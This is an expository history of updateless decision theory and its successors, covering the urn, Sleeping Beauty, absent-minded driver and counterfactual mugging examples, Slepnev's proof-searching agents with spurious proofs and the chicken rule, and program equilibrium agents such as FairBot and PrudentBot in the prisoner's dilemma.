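Dai gave an example to show that an agent that never updates can still learn. An urn contains five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent, S, sees the colours drawn so far and states a probability that the next ball is red. The more probability it gives to the colour that comes up, the better it scores. If the first ball is red, four of the remaining nine are red, so an ordinary agent says 4/9. S gives the same answer for a different reason. Its answer to the input "red" affects only the runs that start with a red ball, and in 4/9 of those the second ball is also red, so saying 4/9 gets the best average score.

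Dai did not know how to build the mathematical intuition module, or how to translate what people want from the physical world into preferences about programs. He called both major open problems. He also used expected utility for mathematical uncertainty only as a placeholder. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010), by a newcomer to LessWrong, argued that Dai's post contained a simple lesson about decisions that readers could separate from the material about AI.

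### Copies and forgetful drivers

Dai had been thinking about agents with copies for years. *SSA and game theory* (Dai, 2002) describes two copies of a person who must each choose option 1 or option 2 without knowing whether they are copy A or copy B. The person wins a good television if A chooses 1 and a worse one if A chooses 2. The person also wins a stereo if B chooses 1 and a good television if B chooses 2. The person prefers either television to the stereo, but would rather have a good television and a stereo than two televisions.

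If each copy thinks "I am A or B with equal probability" and considers only the prize from its own choice, option 2 looks better, and the person ends up with two televisions. Dai had earlier suggested considering yourself to be A and B at once, which favours option 1. In the 2002 post he withdrew this suggestion in favour of ordinary game theory, partly because it would make two people with amnesia cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma even if each cared only about himself. UDT is closer to the suggestion he withdrew. Slepnev, in *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010), summed up the idea as "You're all your copies at once."

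Sleeping Beauty, one of the problems behind the theory that Dai listed in 2012, shows how this works. Beauty wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. Suppose that at each waking she can buy a ticket for c dollars that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. If she always buys, she gains 1 − c after heads and loses 2c after tails. Her average gain is 0.5 × (1 − c) − 0.5 × 2c = 0.5 − 1.5c, so she should buy if the ticket costs less than a third of a dollar. If the experimenter counts only one ticket per experiment, her average gain is 0.5 − c, so she should buy if the ticket costs less than half a dollar. An updateless agent can choose correctly in both games without settling the dispute over whether her probability of heads should be a third or a half.

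Dai's list also includes the Doomsday argument. Suppose you think it equally likely that 200 billion or 200 trillion people will ever live, and you know that you are among the first 200 billion. If you treat yourself as a random person from all of history, you are 1,000 times as likely to be in that group if the total is 200 billion, so you should be almost certain that humanity will end early. An updateless agent leaves each history at 50%, because the first 200 billion people face her decision in both, and asks how much she cares about what happens in each.

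The absent-minded driver, also on the list, is a puzzle that the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published in 1997. A driver has to pass two intersections that look the same, and when she reaches one she cannot remember whether she has already passed the other. Leaving the road at the first is worth 0 to her, leaving at the second is worth 4, and missing both is worth 1. All she can do is choose a probability, p, of driving on each time she reaches an intersection. Her expected payoff is:

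V(p) = (1 − p) × 0 + p(1 − p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it is about 1.33.

Now suppose that she has this plan, reaches an intersection and tries to work out where she is. She always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second two thirds of the time, so she puts the chance that this is the first at 60%. At the second intersection, p would be worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 4 = 4 − 3p. She therefore values p at:

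0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p²

This is highest at p = 1/3, so she wants to abandon her plan, although she always knew she would reach an intersection. If she followed the new plan throughout, she would average only 1. Her mistake is to hold the 60% fixed while changing the p it came from. If she adjusts the two until they are consistent, she gets p = 4/9 and averages about 1.19, still less than under her original plan.

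In UDT, both intersections call S with the same input, so its choice of p applies to both. S chooses p = 2/3, which maximises V(p), without needing a probability for which intersection it is at. This does not show that updating is always a mistake. The economists Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry pointed out that the driver can treat her choice at the other intersection as fixed at 2/3. Driving on now is then worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, and leaving is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so she has no reason to change her plan.

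### Choosing a whole policy

In his 2009 post, Dai had S choose the best output for the input it received. He assumed that doing this for every input would produce the best policy, because S takes into account how its choices in different places are connected. On 19 February 2010 he posted an apparent counterexample.

Omega copies you, tells one copy "1" and the other "2", and asks each to choose A or B. The copies cannot communicate, and they win $10 only if their answers differ. The copy that hears "1" has to estimate what S returns on the input "2". Nothing in the problem favours either letter, so this copy might give each a probability of 50%, which makes A and B worth $5 each. If S breaks ties by choosing the option that comes first alphabetically, both copies choose A and win nothing.

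Dai's repaired version, UDT1.1, puts the input aside and first evaluates every complete policy:

| Answer to "1" | Answer to "2" | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |
| B | B | $0 |

Two policies tie for best, but both copies run the same program and have not yet looked at their inputs, so they break the tie in the same way. Suppose they pick the second row. The copy that heard "1" answers A, the copy that heard "2" answers B, and they win. In McAllister's notation, M now takes a policy f in place of X and Y:

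EU(f) = the sum, over all E, of M(f, E) × U(E)

S finds the best f once and afterwards only has to look up its answer to each input.

The problem can arise without a tie. In an example from LessWrong, someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers her a choice between $10 and $20. She gets nothing if a simulation of her that saw the other side of the coin makes a different choice. Under the original rule, she takes $10 if she thinks the chance that the simulation takes $20 is less than one in three. If she chooses a whole policy instead, she sees that taking $20 whichever side she is shown is best.

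Some readers doubted that the theory needed repairing. One argued that, since Dai had not said how the mathematical intuition works, a designer could build an agent with an intuition that leads the two copies to different answers, and the agent would still be following the original rule. Another called this cheating, because the designer would have worked out the right strategies herself and relabelled them as intuition. The second reader has the better argument, since the theory was supposed to find those strategies. However, no real program could carry out the repair by checking policies one by one, because even 20 bits of input and a yes-or-no answer allow 2^1,048,576 policies.

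### Paying in a world where you can only lose

Many commenters on Nesov's post could not see why anyone would pay once the coin had landed. One reply was to imagine that Omega had instead said, "I would have given you $10,000, but I simulated asking you for $100 and you refused." You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays. Before the toss, both conversations are equally likely, so you should want to be that sort of person, which means paying when Omega asks.

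Another commenter offered a more ordinary case. A lottery van comes to your house while you are out, with two tickets left, one of which wins $10,000. Your friend Bob buys one for you with $100 of his own money, and it loses. Most people would feel they owe him the $100. But others pointed out that you have reasons to pay Bob that don't apply to Omega, such as keeping a friend and encouraging him to do the same again.

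A sceptic can say that she doesn't care what happens in worlds she knows are not real. This is harder to answer than the causal theorist's case for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where people who take one box leave with a million dollars. In counterfactual mugging, everyone Omega asks to pay loses either $100 or nothing. The sceptic's values would lead her to bind herself to pay if she had the chance before the toss, but that gives her no reason to pay afterwards if she hasn't bound herself. The argument for paying is strongest for someone designing an AI, because she writes the program before the coin lands.

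Nesov's commenters also invented "No-mega", which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have *refused* Omega. If the being you meet is No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, paying Omega has an expected value of $4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing has an expected value of $10,000 × p. Paying is therefore better only if p is below about 33%. This calculation is as easy under UDT as the original one, but the answer now depends on how likely you thought each being was before you met one.

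### Which prior?

*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where the 50% in Nesov's calculation comes from. You could have assigned heads that probability before the toss, but Omega's first words to you were that the coin had landed tails. If your starting beliefs, or *prior*, give heads a probability of h, paying is the better policy when 10,000h > 100(1 − h), that is, when h is above about 1%. An updateless AI would refuse to pay if its designers already knew that the coin had landed tails and had put this into its prior.

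An early comment under *Towards a New Decision Theory* suggested that S return whatever its creator would have written for each input in a giant table of answers, given enough time to fill it in. Someone called this "pass the buck" decision theory. This approach specifies a prior, but an AI using it would keep acting on its creator's uncertainty long after it had better information.

Choosing a prior is harder still when Omega uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin. An AI that would refuse to pay after calculating the digit does not get the $10,000 when the digit is favourable, because Omega predicts the refusal. To get the money, the AI would have to choose its policy as if it had not yet calculated the digit. But it needs some mathematics to evaluate policies, and the theory does not specify how much mathematics it should treat as unknown.

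With a fixed prior, reflective consistency follows almost directly from the definition. S already follows the policy that is best according to its prior, so it would gain nothing by rewriting itself before its first input. This is an advantage over the causal and evidential rules, but it covers only problems where the payoff depends on the agent's policy. It does not cover Yudkowsky's Alphabetical Box, which rewards a particular way of thinking. The result also does not establish whether the prior was a good one.

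### Dai's later view

In September 2023 Dai wrote that this line of work had shown decision theory to be more puzzling than anyone had realised, and that he was no longer sure UDT was on the right track. He explained that it had looked like a clear advance early on because it seemed to solve Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging, cooperation between copies and anthropic reasoning all at once, and nobody knew how long the remaining problems would stay unsolved.

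Selfish values are not reflectively consistent. Suppose that Omega will copy you and then let copy 1 pay $1 so that copy 2 receives $10. Beforehand, you would want copy 1 to pay, since you might turn out to be either copy. Afterwards, if you find that you are copy 1 and care only about yourself, you would rather keep the dollar. UDT avoids this conflict by using a utility function over the histories of whole programs, which does not refer to "me". But people do seem to have selfish values, and UDT does not tell them what to do about them.

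Dai also doubted the theory's treatment of anthropic puzzles. UDT turns a disagreement about what Sleeping Beauty should believe into a question about what she cares about. He wondered whether this was right or merely sidestepped the problem, and where those preferences would come from. He also did not see how humans, who cannot read their own source code, could work out which other decisions are logically connected to theirs.

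Vanessa Kosoy, who was developing a mathematical theory of learning agents, objected to calling these problems "wide open". She thought her results so far supported the intuition behind UDT, though not any of the old attempts to formalise it. While working through an example for Dai, she found that some of her earlier claims about how her agents would bargain were wrong. Dai was still comfortable calling most of the problems wide open. By then he had mostly stopped working on decision theory and turned to metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophical problems get solved.

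## The decision theory mailing list and agents that choose by proof, 2010–2012

Dai's updateless theory relied on a "mathematical intuition" module that he did not know how to build. Over the next two years, a few people tried to replace it with a search for formal proofs, which a programmer could write down. They did much of this work on a mailing list called "decision-theory-workshop".

### The list and its members

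Most of the public evidence about the list comes from remarks its members made on LessWrong. The list existed by August 2010, when Vladimir Slepnev turned an email he had sent to it into a LessWrong post. Slepnev and Nesov were the most visible members. Dai also took part, and once asked the list whether decision theory might be a bigger part of building an AI than the others assumed. Drescher was probably a member too. In January 2012, Nesov suggested writing up the group's results, and Slepnev wanted "Wei and Gary" as co-authors. MIRI (2013) announced Slepnev, Dai and Drescher among the participants for a later workshop.

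Some results reached LessWrong only after members of the mailing list had argued about them in private, which made the public discussion hard to follow. In November 2010 Slepnev warned readers that one exchange in the comments relied on a lot of earlier discussion on the list. A year later, a reader suggested two ways to fix a problem with the group's agents and learned that members had already proposed both.

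People at the Institute also worked on the subject. In early 2011 Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran a programme that brought visiting fellows to the Institute for a few months. Murray commented in the interview notes that the fellows were also working to formalise and revise updateless decision theory. Slepnev became a research associate of the Institute on 1 December 2011. The position was unpaid, and he worked as a programmer at Google. He said nobody had sworn him to secrecy.

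These sources do not give the list's start date or full membership. They describe no meeting on decision theory before November 2012, although the list's name suggests it grew out of a workshop or was meant to prepare for one. Karnofsky's notes do not name the fellows who worked on Dai's theory or mention any results. Timelines Wiki's chronology of Dai's writing covers five other mailing lists but not this one. The posts that members chose to share are therefore the best evidence of what the group achieved.

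### Searching for proofs

Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, described a world program that contains an agent program. The world runs the agent, sees what it outputs, and returns a utility. Both programs are deterministic, and the agent can read the code of both. Slepnev credited Yudkowsky, Dai and Nesov with the ideas that led to this and claimed only the formalisation for himself. His agent works as follows:

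1. It searches all proofs up to a fixed length for theorems of the form "if I output a, the world returns u".
2. It picks the theorem with the largest u.
3. It outputs the a in that theorem.

In Newcomb's problem, the world program runs the agent once to make the prediction and once to find out what the agent actually does. Output 1 means taking only box B, and output 2 means taking both boxes. The agent easily proves two theorems:

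- If I output 1, the world returns 1,000,000.
- If I output 2, the world returns 1,000.

The agent can prove these without examining its own code, because both calls run the same program and must give the same answer. It outputs 1 and gets the million.

Because the agent is deterministic and outputs 1, the second theorem is about something that cannot happen. In logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false, whatever Q is. Such a statement is called *vacuously* true. "If I output 2, the world returns 1,000" is therefore true, but so is "if I output 2, the world returns five billion". Why doesn't the agent prove the statement about five billion and take both boxes?

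The agent would act on the proof, output 2 and get 1,000, so its proof system would have proved something false. If the system is sound, this proof does not exist. The agent always gets the amount stated in the theorem it acts on, so it can be wrong only about the options it rejects.

One reader wondered why the agent could not use the two theorems to predict its own choice, prove that it will not output 2, and from that prove anything about what happens if it does. But to predict its choice, the agent would have to show that the rest of its search will not find a theorem that implies a better outcome. A general argument for this would assume that its proof system is consistent, which the system cannot prove. Checking every proof up to the limit would also work, but a proof that wrote out every check would normally be far longer than the limit.

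Another reader suggested a simpler method. The agent could take each possible output, substitute it for every call to itself in the world's code, and run the result. It would then choose the output that does best. This works if the agent can find every place where the world depends on its choice. In September, Nesov described worlds where the agent cannot find them all.

### Finding out what depends on the agent

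In *Controlling Constant Programs*, Nesov (2010) changed Newcomb's problem so that the predictor is a separate program. It always gives the same output as the agent, but its code may look nothing like the agent's. An agent that replaced only the calls to its own program would treat the prediction as fixed and take both boxes. Slepnev's agent can take one box if it proves that the two programs give the same output.

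In another version, the world program receives the agent's action as an explicit input, while the predictor still runs separately inside it. Nesov thought this was misleading, because people are tempted to consider only the input and overlook the prediction. He recommended merging everything into one program with no inputs and letting the agent work out by proof what depends on its choice. He called this "ambient control", because the agent may influence the world through any part logically connected to its output.

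This was progress on a weakness of timeless decision theory, which requires someone to decide where to draw the arrows between computations. A proof-searching agent can infer the connections from the code. But it needs the world's complete code and enormous computing time, and Slepnev agreed that the method was completely impractical. He also limited his claim of good results to worlds that respond only to the agent's output. A world that inspected the agent's code, or measured how long it took to decide, could penalise any particular design. Yudkowsky had restricted his own claims in a similar way.

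### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10. From the world's code, it can prove "if I take the $5, I get $5" and "if I take the $10, I get $10". But suppose it stops searching once it has one theorem about each option, and the theorem it finds about the $10 is "if I take the $10, I get nothing". It then takes the $5. The theorem about the $10 is vacuously true because the agent does not take the $10, and the agent makes the wrong choice even though its proof contains no mistake.

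The group called such proofs *spurious*. Slepnev's original agent does not lose out to them if its limit on proof length is high enough, because it would also find the theorem that taking the $10 yields $10. It acts on the largest amount it finds, so it would get at least $10. Spurious proofs can mislead agents that stop searching early or whose limit is too low for them to prove that theorem.

It is not obvious that spurious proofs exist, since the theorem is true only because the agent finds it and acts on it. Benja Fallenstein was the first to point out the problem, and Nesov and another LessWrong user asked for a precise example. Slepnev proved on the mailing list that an agent could be fooled this way. He then published an example on LessWrong as cousin_it (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*.

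In the example, a separate search program gives the agent a proof. If the proof is valid and shows that one option is best, the agent takes that option. Otherwise it decides in some other way. The search program looks through all possible proofs for a proof of this statement, X:

*If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it does not take the $5, it gets at most $5.*

Let T be the proof system. Löb's theorem shows that T does prove X:

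1. Suppose that X is provable in T.
2. The search program will eventually find a proof of X and give it to the agent.
3. The agent checks the proof, finds that it is valid, and takes the $5.
4. The world pays $5, so the first half of X is true. The second half is vacuously true, because the agent did take the $5.
5. So if X is provable, X is true. T can carry out this reasoning from the code of the programs, so T proves "if X is provable, then X".
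6. By Löb's theorem, T proves X.

The search program therefore finds a proof, and the agent takes $5 when it could have had $10. Checking the proof more carefully would not help, because every step is valid.

This search program was built to find a bad proof, but *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* explains how a designer could build such a program by accident. Suppose the world performs a long calculation before it pays the $10. The non-spurious proof gets longer because it has to follow the calculation. The spurious proof stays about the same length because it can ignore what happens if the agent takes the $10. A program that first checks actions likely to have short proofs might then find the spurious one. If the calculation ended in a payment of nothing instead of $10, the same spurious proof would lead the agent to the right choice.

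Using probabilities instead of proofs does not remove the problem. In a 2010 comment on Slepnev's first post, a reader described a world that pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. The agent's intuition module assigns a probability of 99% to "action 1 pays 1" and to "action 2 pays 5". The agent takes action 2 and gets 5, so both statements are true, the first vacuously because the agent never takes action 1. The module would therefore pass a test that only measured how much probability it gave to false statements. A replacement for Dai's module has to do more than pass such a test.

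### Playing chicken with the universe

People suggested several ways to keep spurious proofs from influencing the agent. One was to ignore a theorem "if P, then Q" when the shortest way to prove it is to disprove P. Slepnev objected that he could defeat this test by altering the proof system to make some proofs longer than others. Another was to trust only proofs that do not use the agent's code. That is enough for the simplest version of Newcomb's problem, but in Nesov's version the agent has to examine its own code to show that the predictor will match it.

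A third suggestion was to give every agent a tiny chance of acting at random, so that no action is impossible. Slepnev replied that this works only if all copies of the agent act at random together. Suppose they do so independently and the agent normally takes both boxes. When it takes one box by chance, the predictor's copy has probably still taken both, so box B is empty. The agent would conclude that taking one box earns nothing.

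Nesov had come up with a more successful rule in April 2011. If the agent can prove that it will not take some action, it should take that action immediately. The group called this "playing chicken with the universe". In December, Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, combined the rule with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. A program that searches for a proof, and stops only when it finds one, will stop if and only if the proof exists. The oracle can therefore tell the agent whether T proves a statement, however long the proof might be. The new agent works as follows:

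1. If T proves that I will not take some action, I take that action.
2. Otherwise, for each action, I find a value u such that T proves "if I take this action, I get u". If there is no such value for some action, I give up.
3. I take the action with the largest u.

In the $5 and $10 problem, T proves the true theorem that taking the $10 yields $10. Suppose T also proved the spurious theorem that taking the $10 yields nothing. Taking the $10 cannot yield both, so T would prove that the agent will not take it. By step 1, the agent would then take the $10, and T would have proved something false. If T is sound, it therefore cannot prove the spurious theorem, so the agent finds only the correct values and takes the $10.

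The rule also blocks the use of Löb's theorem. In the earlier example, a proof of X led the agent to take the $5, which made X true. Under this rule, a proof of X would lead it to take the $10, which would make X false. If T is sound, the agent never finds a proof that triggers step 1, but the rule still works because the agent would act on such a proof if it found one.

An agent without an oracle cannot follow these instructions exactly. If its proof search has no length limit, step 1 never finishes, because the proof it is looking for does not exist. If the search has a limit, T can prove what the agent will do by working through the whole search, although this proof is longer than the limit. Spurious theorems about the other actions then follow. The oracle prevents this because proving in T what the agent will do would require proving that step 1 finds nothing. An inconsistent system proves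 everything, so proving that T does *not* prove something would also prove that T is consistent, which T cannot do if it is consistent.

The rule still helps an agent with a length limit. Suppose step 1 checks every proof of up to a million lines, and the honest proof about the $10 takes 1,000. If there were a spurious proof of 500 lines, combining the two would prove in little more than 1,500 lines that the agent will not take the $10. Step 1 would find this combined proof and the agent would take the $10, contradicting it. Any spurious proof must therefore be almost a million lines long, and the agent can avoid it by considering only proofs of up to half a million lines in step 2. But if the honest proof is longer than a million lines, the rule doesn't give this protection. Slepnev also disliked having a limit at all, because it was an arbitrary number, not one determined by the world's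 code.

T can prove that the repaired agent would take the $5 only if T had proved that it would not. To evaluate this option, the agent therefore has to reason about a situation in which its own proof system has proved something false. This gives the right answer here, but it is far from what people normally mean when they ask what would happen if they took the $5.

### What the repair left open

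Slepnev claimed only that his agent takes the best action when T proves a definite value for every action. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, from January 2012, pointed out that step 3 also assumes the agent can compare those values. It can compare any two fractions, but it cannot always tell which of two real numbers is larger.

A more serious problem is that an agent often cannot prove the exact value of an action. Slepnev had given an example in a list of open problems in November 2010. Action A pays $5 and action B pays $10, and the agent gets another $1 if anyone ever proves that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. The agent cannot prove that this will never happen. Nesov replied that it can still prove that A yields $5 or $6 and that B yields $10 or $11, so B is better.

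Another participant changed the payoffs to show that comparing ranges is not enough. The new example uses P = NP, the unproved claim that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most computer scientists think it is false. Action A now pays $5, plus $6 if anyone ever proves that P ≠ NP. Action B pays $10, plus $5 if anyone ever proves that P = NP. The possible results are:

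| | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Action A | $5 | $11 |
| Action B | $10 | $15 |

The two bonuses depend on opposite discoveries, so B can be the worse choice even though it looks better in both columns. Someone confident that P ≠ NP will eventually be proved should choose A and expect $11 instead of $10. To make this choice, the agent has to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, and a proof search does not provide them.

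Extra computing power can even make an agent do worse. In "agent simulates predictor", also on Slepnev's list, the agent has far more computing power than Omega, so it can simulate Omega and find out what is in box B before it chooses. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 more, so it takes both. Omega cannot simulate the agent, but it can work out by general reasoning that the agent will take both boxes, so it leaves box B empty. A person who cannot simulate Omega would take one box and get the million.

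Nesov thought there was nothing to explain, because the prediction did not depend on the agent's decision. The agent might as well have been facing a rock with "both boxes" written on it. Slepnev and Drescher were not satisfied. Slepnev said that the existing versions of updateless decision theory lacked a concept of when an agent should stop thinking. His diagnosis seems better, because Omega predicts two boxes only after reasoning about how the agent will use its computing power. An agent that could commit to not simulating Omega might get the million, but Slepnev wanted a general theory that produced this behaviour without a special rule.

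Slepnev also had no good answer for games between two different programs with unequal payoffs, although the repaired agent cooperates with an exact copy of itself when the payoffs are symmetric. In August 2014, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen analysed proof-searching agents with "too much self-knowledge" in a paper for MIRI. In February 2015, *From halting oracles to modal logic* restated Slepnev's agent in a modal logic for reasoning about what is provable. Later versions in this logic do not need the chicken rule, and a form of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length removes the need for the oracle.

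These results made it clearer when an agent can safely reason about actions it will not take, but they apply only to small, fully specified worlds where the agent can find the necessary proofs. Functional decision theory inherited the problem of spurious proofs, and as late as February 2023 LessWrong users were discussing a new proposal for avoiding them.

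## Programs that cooperate after reading each other's code

The agent that Slepnev repaired with the chicken rule cooperates with an exact copy of itself. Two AIs built by different people would not be copies, so he and others also looked for programs that could cooperate with a stranger. Their test case was the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses these payoffs, with player 1's listed first:

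| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1 defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting raises a player's score by 1 point and lowers the other player's by 2, whatever the other player does. If both defect, each gets 1 point instead of the 2 they would have had if both had cooperated.

Suppose each player submits a program to play the game, and each program receives the other's source code before it moves. The economist Ken Binmore considered this kind of exchange in 1987, but he thought cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma was still irrational.

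### Cooperating only with a copy

One simple program compares the opponent's code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and otherwise defects. R. Preston McAfee described it in 1984, J. V. Howard in 1988, and the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004. A group at MIRI later called it CliqueBot. Tennenholtz used it to illustrate a *program equilibrium*, a pair of programs in which neither player could do better by changing only their own program.

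Two CliqueBots cooperate and get 2 each. If one player submits any other program, the remaining CliqueBot defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither player has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz also proved that in other games, programs that read each other's code can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what she could guarantee herself.

CliqueBot compares text, so adding a comment or even a single space to one copy makes the two programs defect against each other. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014), in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem*, point out that Howard wrote his version in BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a logical formula, so their programs would have defected against each other. A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of acceptable opponents, but she would have to think of each one in advance. She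 could also have her program simulate the opponent and copy its move, but if the opponent does the same, each simulation starts another one and neither program ever moves.

People on LessWrong reinvented CliqueBot without knowing about the earlier papers, as Slepnev admitted in 2012 in *AI cooperation is already studied in academia as “program equilibrium”*. He had searched with the wrong keywords, and the mathematician Patrick LaVictoire, who searched at his request, had found nothing either. Slepnev wrote that finding the papers gave him "a mini-crisis of faith" and a new appreciation of academia. As far as he knew, though, nobody in academia had discovered the group's other method, which uses Löb's theorem.

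### Slepnev's two puzzles

Slepnev (2010) introduced that method in *AI cooperation in practice* with a puzzle about a single program. The program searches all proofs up to some enormous length for a proof that it will return 1. If it finds such a proof, it returns 1, and otherwise it returns 0. Several readers expected 0, because the program seems to need its output before it can compute that output.

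Slepnev argued that the program returns 1. Its code ensures that if a short enough proof of "this program returns 1" exists, the program returns 1. The proof system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it also proves that the program returns 1. The search finds that proof.

He was not sure of this, having studied the subject for only four days, and he invited readers to check it. Cousin_it's *AI cooperation in practice*, on the LessWrong wiki, gives the full argument for a program that looks first for a proof that it returns 1, then for a proof that it returns 2, and then 3. A reader asked why the same reasoning would not show that it returns 2. That would require the proof system to prove that the program returns 2 if a proof of "this program returns 2" exists. But this holds only if the search for 1 has already failed, which the system cannot prove.

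Slepnev's harder puzzle has two programs, A and B. Each searches for a proof that A and B make the same choice, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. They may use different proof systems and length limits. If both find such a proof, both cooperate, so their choices match. Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists, so both programs find it and cooperate.

This was a version of a strategy Yudkowsky had proposed but could not make work in general, which was to cooperate if and only if the other player would make the same choice as you. A reader had found a problem when the opponent always defects. If you defect too, your choices match, which seems to mean that you should have cooperated. Slepnev's program avoids this contradiction because it acts on what it can prove. If it found a proof that the choices match, it would cooperate with a defector, and the choices would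 not match. A sound proof system cannot prove a false statement, so the program finds no such proof within its limit and defects.

### FairBot

LaVictoire worked on a simpler version at a MIRI workshop in April 2013 and announced a preprint on LessWrong that June. The paper, *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* by Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, appeared in January 2014. *Robust Cooperation*, a history that MIRI published the next month, traces the result back to Slepnev's agent with a halting oracle.

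The paper's main program, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a proof in Peano arithmetic that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The search has no limit on proof length, so FairBot would need unlimited computing power.

What happens when two FairBots meet? Suppose that different people wrote them, so that their code differs. Let A be the statement "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B the statement "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". As before, □P means that a proof of P exists. Peano arithmetic proves each of these lines:

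1. □B → A. This is FairBot 1's rule.
2. □A → B. This is FairBot 2's rule.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). A proof of both statements gives a proof of each.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B). Combine lines 1, 2 and 3.
5. A and B. Apply Löb's theorem to line 4.

Peano arithmetic proves both statements, so each FairBot finds the proof it is searching for, and both cooperate. Slepnev had proved this in an unpublished draft.

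The same argument cannot show that both programs defect. Löb's theorem would require a proof that "if it is provable that both defect, then both defect". But FairBot defects only if there is *no* proof that its opponent cooperates. A proof that the opponent defects rules out a proof that it cooperates only if Peano arithmetic is consistent, and Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The argument works for cooperation because FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates.

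If Peano arithmetic is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so the most an opponent can get is 2, by cooperating. Two FairBots are therefore a program equilibrium, just like two CliqueBots, but they don't need to have the same code. They can be written in different programming languages and can even use proof systems that contradict each other. Barasz and colleagues describe one FairBot whose axioms include "Peano arithmetic is consistent" and another whose axioms include "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". Everything in the five steps is provable in both systems, so these two also cooperate.

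### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, because it is easy to prove what CooperateBot will do. FairBot gets 2 from this game, when it could have defected and got 3. The paper's other main program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if both of these are true:

- Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent will cooperate with PrudentBot.
- A stronger system, PA+1, proves that the opponent would defect against DefectBot, which always defects.

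CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets 3.

PA+1 is Peano arithmetic with the extra axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot needs it to prove that programs like FairBot defect against DefectBot. FairBot defects because Peano arithmetic has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA+1 can prove that no such proof exists, but Peano arithmetic cannot, because this would mean proving its own consistency. If PrudentBot used only Peano arithmetic for both tests, it would not even cooperate with itself.

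PA+1 proves that FairBot would defect against DefectBot, so PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot if Peano arithmetic proves that FairBot will cooperate. FairBot cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that PrudentBot will. The five steps above therefore apply again, and both cooperate. Two PrudentBots cooperate with each other for the same reason.

The table shows what the program in each row does against the program in each column, with the points it gets in brackets. C means it cooperates and D means it defects.

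| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | C (2) | C (0) | C (0) | C (2) | C (0) |
| DefectBot | D (3) | D (1) | D (1) | D (1) | D (1) |
| CliqueBot | D (3) | D (1) | C (2) | D (1) | D (1) |
| FairBot | C (2) | D (1) | D (1) | C (2) | C (2) |
| PrudentBot | D (3) | D (1) | D (1) | C (2) | C (2) |

In this group, no program does better than PrudentBot against any opponent except CliqueBot, which cooperates only with its own copies.

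A program needs some test like PrudentBot's test with DefectBot to treat FairBot and CooperateBot differently. Suppose a program considers only what it can prove about how the opponent will treat it. If Peano arithmetic proves that this program cooperates with FairBot, then Peano arithmetic also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. The program then can't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot, so it has to cooperate with both or neither.

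PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. Barasz and colleagues think people object to this because they imagine CooperateBot as a person. They describe someone with a cold who would rather stay at home than infect her friends. The virus could mutate and put her in hospital, where it would have a small chance of causing an outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. She is therefore in a prisoner's dilemma with a virus that cooperates, yet nobody thinks she should go out and spread it in return. If the virus could predict her behaviour and respond to it, she might want to negotiate, but then it would no longer be a CooperateBot. If she cared about the virus's welfare as much as her friends' health, the payoffs would no longer be those of a prisoner's dilemma. This seems a good defence of PrudentBot, as long as the payoffs already include everything the player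 cares about.

### Why no program is best

No program does best against every opponent, because an opponent can reward or punish any feature of the code it reads. For any program X, someone could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. The paper also describes TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. PrudentBot gets a payoff of 1 against TrollBot, while CooperateBot gets 2.

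The authors hoped to avoid such cases by considering only "modal agents", programs that decide based only on what is provable about how the opponent acts towards them and towards certain simpler programs. FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents, but CliqueBot is not, because its choice depends on how the opponent's code is written. However, TrollBot is also a modal agent, and any modal agent that defects against DefectBot will fail to cooperate with some very cautious variants of FairBot. The authors thought PrudentBot was good enough against the opponents it was likely to meet, and that TrollBot was unlikely to arise naturally, but they had no formal way to express this.

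They also didn't know how to extend the method to games with several good outcomes. Two programs that can prove things about each other may both want to avoid a bad result and still disagree about how to divide the gains. With three players, the problem becomes much like Hanson's puzzle about dividing a pie by majority vote.

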